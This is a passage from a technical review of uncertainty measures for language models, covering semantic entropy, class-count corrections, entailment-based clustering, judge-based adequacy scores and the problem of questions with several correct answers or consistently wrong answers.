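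In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculated when ten samples are likely to miss a meaning. If the second most common meaning is half as probable as the first, the third a third as probable, and so on, we should expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that they have not caught at all. McCabe and colleagues adapted a formula based on this idea, known as the Good–Turing estimator. With $n$ responses in $k$ classes, of which $f_1$ contain a single response, the estimated total number of classes is:

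$$\hat{S} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

Suppose ten responses fall into five classes with 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. Then $f_1$ is 3, and the estimate is 50/7, or about 7.1 classes. The formula assumes that the missing classes are about as probable as those in the sample. They are usually rarer, so the true number may well be higher.

If every response is in a class of its own, the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues then use the Laplacian score of Lin and colleagues instead, and in all other cases they take whichever of the two estimates is larger. They correct the entropy with a method from ecology. Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the share of the sample in class $i$, and let $q_i = \hat{p}_i \, k/\hat{S}$ be that share after scaling it down to leave room for the missing classes. The corrected entropy is:

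$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \ln q_i}{1 - (1 - q_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the chance that a class with probability $q_i$ appears at least once in $n$ samples. This chance is small for rare classes, so dividing by it gives more weight to the rare classes that do appear, to make up for those that don't. In the example, the correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81, provided the Laplacian score is no higher than 7.1.

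McCabe and colleagues tested this correction on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters: Phi 3.5, Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so they compared estimates from ten samples with a probability-weighted estimate from a hundred. The correction reduced the average squared error for every model on all four datasets. On BioASQ, for example, the error for Llama 3.1 fell from 1.68 to 0.80. A hundred samples can still miss rare answers, so the remaining errors may be larger than these figures suggest.

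The estimated number of classes was also useful on its own. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven measures by how well they identified incorrect responses. Their estimate of the number of classes and the Laplacian score both did better than every version of semantic entropy, and about as well as kernel language entropy.

However, they assumed the responses were sorted into classes correctly, and sorting mistakes can make the correction harmful. Suppose two of the three single responses in the example are paraphrases of the most common answer. The correct class sizes are then 7, 2 and 1, which give an estimate of 3.3 classes instead of 7.1. A comparison rule that splits paraphrases creates many classes with one member, and each of these raises the formula's estimate of how many classes are missing.

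### Where entailment goes wrong

In practice, an entailment model can match response A with B and B with C but not A with C, which violates transitivity, the last of Liu's three conditions. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this problem and noted that the classes may therefore depend on the order of the responses.

Suppose a lenient entailment model matches "Olympia, Greece" with both "Olympia" and "Greece", but does not match "Olympia" with "Greece". If "Olympia, Greece" comes first, the other two join its class, and the entropy is zero. If "Olympia" comes first, "Olympia, Greece" joins its class, but the program compares "Greece" only with "Olympia" and puts it in a new class. The entropy by counting is then 0.64, although the three responses are the same. Kuhn and colleagues inspected their classes and did not consider this a noticeable problem in practice.

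To address this, Liu checks every pair of texts and treats each decision as a noisy measurement. The method assumes that the comparing model outputs "yes" with one probability when two texts have the same meaning and with another when they don't. It then uses a standard technique called spectral clustering to look for the groups that best explain the pattern of yeses. Liu proved that the error caused by faulty grouping shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of texts, $n$, grows, if the number of groups is known and none is too small. The proof covers random errors. If an entailment model regularly rejects texts with the same meaning when their lengths are very different, the grouping may reproduce that mistake.

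Differences in length do cause trouble, because a fuller answer entails a shorter one but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and only "1998" in another. The measure put these in different classes and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. (The archivist who needed the exact date of the Berlin Wall's fall would have wanted them kept apart.)

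Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, proposed accepting entailment in either direction. They take the larger of the two entailment probabilities between a new response and each member of a class, and average it over all members instead of checking only one. The response joins the class with the highest average, or starts a new class if that average is below a threshold. With $k$ existing classes, the threshold is $0.5/(0.5 + k)$, which is 0.33 for one class and 0.2 for two.

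This fixes the BSkyB case but can merge answers that contradict each other. Suppose a class contains "1 October 1998" and "1998", and the next response is "3 March 1998". The new response entails "1998", so an ideal entailment model gives that pair a score of 1. It contradicts "1 October 1998", so that pair scores 0. The average is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.33, so both dates end up in the same class.

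Kaur and colleagues tested their rule on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They used the same kind of average accuracy as Lin and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge. On this measure, the rule improved on semantic entropy by about 0.6 percentage points on both CoQA and TriviaQA. The Laplacian score did as well as the rule or slightly better.

### A comparison rule and an aggregator

In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues pointed out that all these measures have the same two parts. A comparison rule $s$ scores every pair of responses, which gives a matrix $S$, and an aggregator $F$ turns that matrix into a single number:

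$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

The probability-weighted version of semantic entropy also uses the probabilities of the responses. Researchers had put most of their effort into designing aggregators, such as entropy over classes, the Laplacian score and kernel language entropy. For the comparison rule, they had usually used a model built for another task, such as an entailment model or a sentence encoder. A sentence encoder turns texts into vectors, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.

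To test how well these models compare answers, Hoche and colleagues collected Llama 3.1 8B's responses to NQ-Open questions and formed pairs whose relation they knew. Each test used 1,000 pairs, except the one on internal states, which used 491. They later ran their own comparison rule on the same pairs.

| Pair of responses | Same answer? | Average similarity with an existing model | With their trained rule |
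|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | sentence encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer ending in the same four words | no | Llama's internal states: 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | yes | entailment model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | yes | entailment model: 0.27; sentence encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

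The sentence encoder's output barely changed when "Alfred Wallace" replaced "Charles Darwin" in an answer about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, because the rest of the sentence was the same. It scored such contradictory answers as far more similar than "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The entailment model made the opposite mistake and treated extra detail as a difference in meaning.

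Their own rule is a sentence encoder that reads the question together with each response. For training, they sampled ten responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, mark them against the reference answers. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct responses and one incorrect one. From each they repeatedly drew a correct response $a$, another correct response $b$ and an incorrect response $z$, and adjusted the encoder to reduce this quantity:

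$$\max\big(0,\; s(a, z) - s(a, b) + 0.2\big)$$

The training loss is zero once the similarity between the two correct responses exceeds the similarity between the correct and incorrect ones by at least 0.2. All three responses answer the same question, so the encoder can only separate them by the part that states the fact, not by topic. When Hoche and colleagues took the incorrect responses from other questions instead, most of the benefit disappeared.

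They then substituted this rule into seven existing measures and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the models worked with text (Qwen2.5 7B, Phi 3.5 mini and Mistral 7B) and three answered questions about images (Idefics2 8B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA 1.5 7B). The new rule improved AUROC in 120 of the 126 cases. On average, semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73 and kernel language entropy from 0.68 to 0.76. The best measure after the change scored 0.08 higher than the best one before it. The rule is also faster, because the encoder processes each response once instead of once per pair. Comparing twenty responses took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second.

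Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison rule, rather than the aggregator, limits these measures. Their figures are better evidence that the rule matters than that the aggregator doesn't. With the same entailment model, moving from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.68, more than half of what semantic entropy gained from the new rule. Even with the new rule, semantic entropy remained 0.03 behind kernel language entropy. Some of that gap comes from the similarity cut-off for putting two responses in the same class, which they fixed at 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 would have raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75.

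The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. Before the change, semantic entropy scored 0.58 on TriviaQA, far below the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues had reported. Hoche and colleagues let the models answer at any length, which is closer to ordinary use, but a DeBERTa entailment model handles such answers poorly. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for brief sentences and used GPT-3.5 to compare them. The gain therefore shows that the trained rule is much better than DeBERTa on responses of varying length, but it does not show how the rule would compare with a strong language model that reads two responses and decides whether they agree.

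An ordinary sentence encoder can also do better than the score of 0.91 for contradictory answers suggests. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) used one without further training. They put the question in front of each response, encoded the two together, grouped the vectors by distance and computed entropy over the groups. This method had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings across Falcon 7B Instruct, LLaMA 2 7B, its chat version and Gemma 7B. The margins over semantic entropy were mostly small, such as 0.80 against 0.78 for LLaMA 2 7B on TriviaQA.

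Raveendran and colleagues tuned two settings for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC. This tuning requires responses already marked as correct or incorrect, whereas semantic entropy needs no such labels. Their procedure also forms at least two groups unless the vectors are nearly identical, so a model that always answers Paris but words it differently still has an entropy above zero.

### When a question has several right answers

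Hoche and colleagues use correctness to infer which responses have the same meaning, instead of giving their encoder direct labels for shared meaning. They explicitly assume that all correct responses to a question have the same meaning, which is reasonable for a question like "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?"

It fails for a prompt such as "Name a country that borders Germany", which has nine correct answers. If the sampled responses include "France" and "Poland", the judge marks both as correct, and training makes the encoder treat them as equivalent. "Spain" is incorrect, so training pushes it away from both. But "France" is no closer in meaning to "Poland" than to "Spain", which differs from the other two only in being a wrong answer.

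This conflicts with what the encoder is supposed to learn. Hoche and colleagues say that it learns which answers are equivalent, not which are true. In their example, two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid have a similarity of 0.98, the same as two ways of saying that it is Paris. But for the question about Germany's neighbours, the encoder could meet its training objective only with information about which countries border Germany. Without that information, it may learn to treat all plausible answers to this kind of question as equivalent, and would then group "Spain" with the others.

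The researchers never train the encoder to treat two incorrect responses as equivalent, because answers can be wrong in different ways. However, their method does not account for the fact that correct answers can differ too.

The assumption also makes the comparison rule depend on the judge's standards, so a stricter judge would have produced a different rule from the same responses. If the reference answer is "1989" and the judge also accepts "9 November 1989", the encoder learns to ignore the day and month.

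Questions with many right answers are probably rare in the data behind the 120 improvements, because the training questions and text benchmarks mostly call for a single fact. The results are therefore good evidence about single-fact questions but little evidence about more open prompts. McCabe and colleagues assembled a more suitable test set of 131 questions, each with up to 722 correct meaning classes, but used it only to study sample size.

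Even a comparison rule that makes no mistakes can give a misleading score for such questions, as with the Italian newspaper. A model that chooses evenly among Germany's nine neighbours has an entropy of $\ln 9$, or 2.20, although all its responses are right.

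## Does disagreement among answers show that the model is wrong?

A model can have high semantic entropy and make no mistakes, as with the question about Germany's neighbours. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has zero semantic entropy on that question but is always wrong. Measures such as semantic entropy therefore work only to the extent that disagreement among sampled responses correlates with error, which depends on the questions and the model.

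### When different answers are all acceptable

"What is a date?" has several good answers, because a date can be a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses this question to argue that variation in meaning does not show that a model is performing poorly. The table adapts their example, with ten invented responses for each of four models.

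| Model | Sampled responses | Semantic entropy | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a fruit" 4 times, "a day in the calendar" 3 times, "a romantic meeting" 3 times | 1.09 | 1 |
| B | "a kind of fish" 4 times, "a river in Spain" 3 times, "a woodwind instrument" 3 times | 1.09 | 0 |
| C | "a fruit" 10 times | 0 | 1 |
| D | "a kind of fish" 10 times | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy is the same for A and B, although every response from A is acceptable and none from B is. It is also the same for C and D, although D is always wrong. The last column separates the good models from the bad ones. This is the measure that Ilia and Aziz propose, and they call it PROBAR, for the probability a model assigns to adequate responses. A judge $a$ looks at each of $N$ sampled responses and returns 1 if the response is adequate and 0 if it is not. PROBAR is the average:

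$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x, y_n)$$

Here "adequate" means acceptable under some plausible reading of the prompt, so PROBAR does not measure whether a response suits the person asking. Model C scores 1 even if the user wanted to know about calendars.

Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and checked how well each measure predicted whether the model's main response was correct. One of their datasets, Abg-COQA, contains questions about short passages. In one passage a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" The researchers used 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions from this set, along with 1,070 ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA. In a third task the model had to supply the next word of a text. For half of those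 200 prompts they gave the model the wrong text, so that it would fail.

In nearly every comparison, PROBAR had a higher AUROC than entropy over strings, semantic entropy, or OPT's own assessment of whether its response was plausible. The exceptions were a tie on Abg-COQA and the result for the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. The OPT models' responses to AmbigQA questions differed mostly in wording, so they rarely contained the variety of good answers that makes semantic entropy misleading.

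A better rule for comparing responses would not have made semantic entropy match PROBAR. For 50 ambiguous questions, Ilia and Aziz sorted the responses into meaning classes by hand, and PROBAR with an automated judge still outperformed semantic entropy. However, they had divided semantic entropy by its maximum for the number of classes in the sample, which gives two classes of five responses each the same score as ten classes of one response each. McCabe and colleagues found that the number of classes is itself a good predictor of error, so this choice may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

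With PROBAR, the difficulty lies in judging responses rather than comparing them. The judge for Abg-COQA, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024 called Mistral Nemo, had no access to the reference answers. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 76 to 77 per cent of responses. When the researchers picked at random among the responses it had accepted, about 69 per cent were correct, the same as for the models' main responses. The judge was therefore poor at filtering single responses, and PROBAR relies on averaging its verdicts over several.

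The judge was also newer than the OPT models, which date from 2022, so some of PROBAR's advantage may come from the judge's greater knowledge. A developer whose model is the strongest available has no more knowledgeable judge to use. If the judge and the model make the same factual error, PROBAR will be high for a wrong answer.

### What the spread of answers can reveal

PROBAR needs a judge because the distribution of answers does not contain enough information by itself. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved this for every score that depends only on a model's distribution over meaning classes. They call that distribution $p$ and compare it with $p^*$, the true distribution over correct answers. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they treat as the model's epistemic uncertainty:

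$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y} p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

When only one answer, $y^*$, is correct, the divergence reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$, which is large if the model gives the correct answer a low probability. High entropy is then a reliable warning. A model that divides its probability evenly among four answers can give the correct answer at most 0.25, so its divergence is at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

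Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because the model may have put all its probability on a wrong answer. But a model whose average divergence is low cannot do this often. Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions a model gives one answer at least 99 per cent of the probability. Whenever that answer is wrong, the correct one has at most 1 per cent, so the divergence is at least 4.6. If the average divergence over all questions is 0.5, at most 14 per cent of the confident answers can therefore be wrong, though we cannot tell from the entropy which ones they are.

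Neither guarantee holds when several answers are correct. Suppose we ask for one component of the fire triangle, and a model answers "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a third of the time each. All three are correct, so if the true distribution is also even, the divergence is zero. If only "oxygen" were correct, the divergence would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A score computed from the model's three probabilities alone would be the same in both cases.

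The general proof works the same way. With $K$ classes, $p$ must assign at least one class a probability of $1/K$ or less. If that class is the only correct answer, the divergence is at least $\ln K$, whereas if the true distribution equals $p$, the divergence is zero.

Disagreement between models doesn't prove error either. If three models each always name a different component of the fire triangle, they disagree completely, yet the average of their answer distributions is exactly right if the three answers are equally good.

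The proof does not apply to methods that bring in more information. A judge who reads the question is one source. Another is a second round of sampling with clearer prompts, which Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. They generate several clarifications $c$ of a question, sample answers to each, and split the total entropy:

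$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big] + I(Y; c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy that remains once the question is clear, and they attribute it to lack of knowledge. The second measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, which they attribute to ambiguity. (The formula has the same form as the standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but clarifications replace the model's parameters and the two terms swap roles.)

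Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. Suppose a model answers "the Yankees" half the time and "Yogi Berra" the other half, which gives a total entropy of 0.69. If it always names the Yankees when the question specifies teams and Berra when it specifies players, the first term is zero and all the entropy comes from ambiguity. Walha and colleagues use an entropy based on eigenvalues, like the one in kernel language entropy, but the split works the same way.

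This approach helps only when the question is unclear. "Name a country that borders Germany" is clear but has several correct answers, so clarifying it would leave the answers as varied as before, and the method would attribute that variety to the model's lack of knowledge.

### Tests on questions with several answers

To test their theory, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers to real questions. They estimated it by counting how often the English Wikipedia supports each correct answer. For the fire triangle, they found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

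They then sampled thirty responses to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They took pairs of questions and checked how often a measure gave a higher score to the question with the larger divergence. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA. None of the seven measures exceeded 0.67 on either ambiguous set. On the most ambiguous questions, several measures ranked more than half of the pairs in the wrong order.

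The problem was worse for larger models on MAQA, as the scores for semantic entropy on the base versions of Gemma 3 show.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model has often learned none of the answers, so its high entropy does reflect a lack of knowledge. A larger model is more likely to have learned several, and varied answers are then a sign of knowledge. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will be of little use on such questions for the much stronger models of late 2026. On AmbigQA, however, model size made hardly any difference.

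These results concern how closely a model's distribution matches Wikipedia's, not whether its responses are correct. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its divergence is about 2.2 because it never mentions heat or fuel. (Tomov and colleagues give a missing answer a probability of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that answers "oxygen" half the time and "water" the other half has an only slightly higher divergence, about 2.4, although half of its responses are wrong. Someone who needs a single component has no reason to distrust the first model. A measure with a near-random score in this test may therefore still be useful for catching wrong responses.

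In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues tested how well uncertainty measures identify wrong answers, comparing questions that have one answer with matched questions that have several. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its most uncertain responses. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for always discarding the worst responses first. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on questions with several. The score for confidence that models stated in words fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26. However, 7 of the 16 measures did slightly better on questions with several answers for Qwen 2.5 14B, as did 4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

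Both studies found that disagreement is a weaker sign of model error when several answers are acceptable, but they differ on how much weaker. A score of 0.43 is well above chance. The most likely reason is that Goloburda and colleagues counted any acceptable answer as a success, while Tomov and colleagues also required the right mixture of answers.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried to improve the measures by adding information about ambiguity. They trained one small network to predict from uncertainty scores whether a response was wrong, and another to predict whether the question was ambiguous. They used the second prediction either to choose between two versions of the error predictor or to adjust its output. They tested six measures on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B, versions of both trained to give more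 varied answers, and A²Search 7B, a model trained to recognise ambiguous questions.

With the network's ambiguity predictions, the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy for Qwen3 14B rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. Ambiguity seems to explain only part of this improvement. When the team replaced the predictions with ambiguity labels, assigned by people for AmbigQA and by a Qwen model for TriviaQA, the ratio reached only 0.47 and 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But their ambiguity predictor uses uncertainty scores and the number and size of the meaning classes, so it may also pick up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity.

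They also found that models made more mistakes on ambiguous questions. Qwen3 14B was right on 55 per cent of the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 50 per cent of the ambiguous ones, even though the judge accepted any of the listed answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, accuracy was about the same for questions with one answer and with several. The two studies used different kinds of questions. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" is clear and has two correct answers, whereas "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" may refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. Some of the disagreement on unclear questions probably comes from error.

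The other extreme is yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Staliūnaitė and colleagues accepted both "yes" and "no" for these, so all five models were marked right every time, whether or not their samples agreed. On the small test set that contained these questions, semantic entropy had a rejection ratio of only 0.09 for Qwen3 14B.

One measure in these studies, iterative prompting (Yadkori and colleagues, 2024), was meant to handle questions with several correct answers. It puts other answers in the prompt and checks whether the model changes its own, assuming that a model with good knowledge will not. It scored no higher than 0.60 on MAQA in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. Its rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA was 0.01.

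### When the answers agree and are wrong

Agreement among samples can be misleading too. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al.) tested models on questions that left out necessary context, such as the region or year. The models hardly ever responded with a clarifying question. They usually interpreted the question the same way each time, so their samples agreed, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

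Models can also be consistently wrong about clear questions. Chen and colleagues use the example of a model that answers "Sydney" every time to present the argument of *Position*. They argue that the high AUROCs of semantic entropy and similar measures don't show that consistency is a good enough sign of correctness, because those averages mostly reflect easy cases in which a model is unsure about its mistakes.

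Suppose, for example, that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, giving the same answer in every sample. Its answers vary between samples on 150 of the questions it gets wrong, but on the other 50 it repeats the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy is higher for the 150 than for any correct answer, but it is zero for both the 50 and the correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.875. If we discard every answer with an entropy above zero, accuracy rises from 80 to 94 per cent. The remaining errors are the 50 consistent ones, and no entropy threshold can remove them without also removing all the correct answers.

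Whether 94 per cent is good enough depends on what the answers are for. It may be enough for a quiz, but Chen and colleagues have medicine and law in mind, where a few confident errors can do serious harm.

*Position* does not report how common such errors are, but some results from Tomov and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning can make them more common. The tuned models gave one answer on most questions, even when several were correct. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B to 0.76 for the tuned one, and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B. If a model gives the same answer in every sample whether it is right or wrong, the samples can't show which it is. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the score rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.

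Disagreement among the three tuned models did better, scoring 0.87 at predicting the errors of their combined answer on TriviaQA. This is presumably because models from different developers do not all make the same mistakes. Tomov and colleagues combined models that already existed. Chen and colleagues dismiss ensembles as requiring too much compute, but their objection concerns several copies of a large model, each trained separately.

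### Do these measures only sort a model's outputs?

Chen and colleagues argue in *Position* that the problem of consistent errors comes from misunderstanding what these measures are. They describe mainstream methods as a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels that say what the groups should be. An analyst who clusters customers can check from the data alone that the groups are compact and well separated, but not that they correspond to anything real. Similarly, a tight cluster of responses shows only that a model repeats itself.

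The comparison fits semantic entropy and the Laplacian score, which both look for groups among the responses. It is less convincing for methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true. For these methods, Chen and colleagues point out that the internal states of Qwen2.5 32B form separate regions for answers the model rates as probably true and probably false. We would expect separate regions in almost any network that has to choose between two outputs, including one trained on correct labels.

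Chen and colleagues also exempt some methods from the criticism, such as entropy over tokens, ensembles, and classifiers trained on responses that people have marked correct or incorrect. But entropy over tokens can't detect a model's false belief any better than semantic entropy can. The failing methods all use only the model itself, whether or not they involve clusters. Chen and colleagues in effect accept this when they extend the criticism to every measure not grounded in outside facts.

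Their own experiment supports a different point. They applied three measures to Qwen2.5 32B's answers to school science questions from the QASC dataset and compared which questions each measure ranked as most uncertain. Overlap is the number of questions that both measures in a pair flagged, divided by the number that at least one flagged. The last row, calculated for comparison, gives the overlap expected by chance.

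| Measures | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and Laplacian score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and the model's own verdict | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Laplacian score and the model's own verdict | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random selections | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.08 means only about 15 per cent of the questions flagged by one measure were also flagged by the other. At an overlap of 0.22, fewer than 40 per cent were. Both shares are higher than chance would produce, but a developer who sends the most uncertain tenth of questions to a human reviewer would send mostly different questions depending on which measure they used.

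The result comes from one model and one dataset, and it does not show that any of the measures is bad. Two measures could catch different errors, and combining them would then help. For example, the model's own verdict might flag some answers that it gives consistently but does not rate as true. To check whether the measures catch different errors, we would need to know which of the flagged answers were wrong. The table does show that which questions the model is "most uncertain about" depends on the measure chosen.

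### Should uncertainty track belief or truth?

Chen and colleagues consider how a Bayesian statistician might reply. On this view, probabilities describe what it is reasonable to believe given the evidence, and a model's evidence is its training data. If the data repeatedly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model trained on it should be confident in that answer, and a good measure should reflect that confidence. The fault lies in the data or the training, and someone who expects the measure to detect the error is confusing accuracy about what the model believes with accuracy about the world.

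*Position* accepts that belief and truth are different, and that scientists may want to measure a model's belief to understand the model. But it argues that in practice a measure is useful only if it separates correct responses from incorrect ones. It calls a measure that reports high confidence in a falsehood "an accomplice to the error rather than a safeguard". It adds that researchers already apply this standard when they evaluate uncertainty measures with AUROC, which compares the scores with whether the answers are correct.

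The Bayesian reply does show that high confidence in a false answer does not necessarily mean the measure is faulty. If someone learned a mistake at school, asking how sure they are won't uncover it, and we would not normally blame the question. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, said explicitly that it would miss consistent mistakes.

Researchers use AUROC to test how well a model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. This is weaker support than it seems for equating confidence with correctness, because confidence can be evidence of correctness without being the same thing. A barometer measures air pressure, for example, even though people test it by whether it predicts rain.

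Chen and colleagues have a stronger argument about safety. If a hospital uses semantic entropy to decide which answers a doctor should check, a score that accurately reflects the model's false belief does not protect the patient. But refining the score would not solve this, because a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood can produce the same samples as one that has learned a fact. The missing information has to come from outside the model, and Chen and colleagues also recommend this, by training on labelled answers and checking claims against external sources. The result would be an error detector or a fact-checker, and whether to call its output "uncertainty" is mostly a matter of terminology.

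The Bayesian defence also assumes that the measures capture a model's beliefs accurately, which is doubtful. A Bayesian would average over all the models that fit the training data, but semantic entropy uses samples from only one. Changing the temperature changes those samples without changing what the model has learned. Chen and colleagues add that training on human preferences pushes a model's probabilities away from the true ones and rewards an authoritative tone. The tuned models that Tomov and colleagues tested usually gave a single answer where several were correct, but that does not mean they had ruled out the others. When asked to name a component of the fire triangle, a model that always answers "oxygen" may still have learned that heat and fuel are components too.

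## What can serve as ground truth when many answers are acceptable?

Researchers cannot tell from a model's samples alone whether it has learned a fact or a falsehood, so to test an uncertainty measure they have to compare the responses with something outside the model. For "What is the capital of Australia?" a single reference answer is enough. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, researchers can ask a judge whether each response is adequate, as Ilia and Aziz did for PROBAR. They have also tried lists of answers, collections of human writing, checks on individual claims, and artificial tasks with a known solution.

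### Lists of reference answers

The obvious step is to record several reference answers and accept a response that matches any of them. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al.) does this for its questions with several answers, using lists from the MAQA dataset and GPT-5 as the judge.

Such lists easily miss valid answers. Suppose the list for "Name an ocean that borders the United States" contains only the Pacific and the Atlantic. The judge then marks "the Arctic" as wrong, even though Alaska has a coast on the Arctic Ocean. A model that names each of the three oceans equally often has a measured accuracy of 67 per cent instead of 100. Omissions like this do the most harm to models that know more than the person who wrote the list. They can also make a model seem to lack knowledge that it has. Goloburda and colleagues took an incorrect answer to mean that the model lacked knowledge, which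 holds only if the list is complete.

One remedy is to use only questions whose correct answers can all be listed. MACE, a benchmark described in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), covers subjects in which each question has a fixed number of correct answers that anyone can verify on Wikipedia. Its designers excluded matters of opinion and facts that change often, and tested each subject by trying to write at least 200 questions with verified answers. These restrictions make the answer lists more reliable, but they rule out most open-ended prompts, because nobody could write a complete list of answers to a question like "How should I spend a weekend in Lisbon?"

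Lists also go out of date. In 2019 the right answer to "How many moons does Saturn have?" was 82, but astronomers have since found many more. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular factuality benchmarks and eight models, and found that a considerable share of the benchmark entries no longer matched the facts. A model with newer knowledge loses marks on these entries.

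Another remedy is to let the judge look beyond the list of answers. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model answers questions about a passage, and the judge is told that the list may be incomplete and to decide from the passage when it is. The passage then replaces the list as ground truth, and the marks depend on how well the judge reads it.

Even a complete list of acceptable answers doesn't show how often a model should give each one. If a question asks for one part of the fire triangle, the list would show that "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all correct, but not whether a model should give them equally often.

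### The spread of human responses

To get weights, researchers can put the same prompt to many people and count their answers. Suppose we ask 100 people to name a fruit. Forty say apple, 30 banana, 20 orange and 10 mango. These shares give a target distribution $p^*$, and we can measure how far a model's distribution $p$ is from it:

$$d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p^*(y) - p(y)\big|$$

If the model answers "apple" 90 per cent of the time and "banana" 10 per cent, the distance is 0.5, so half of its responses would have to change to match the human shares. If it were scored against a list of reference answers instead, the same model would have perfect accuracy.

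Counting does not work for stories, because no two people write the same one. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, therefore compared how much stories by people and by models vary. They took 500 prompts from a Reddit forum for creative writing, each with ten stories by different people. For each prompt, they generated ten stories with each of four models (GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) under each of five sampling settings, 100,000 stories in all. For each set of ten stories, they measured how much pairs of stories differed on average in meaning, vocabulary and grammar.

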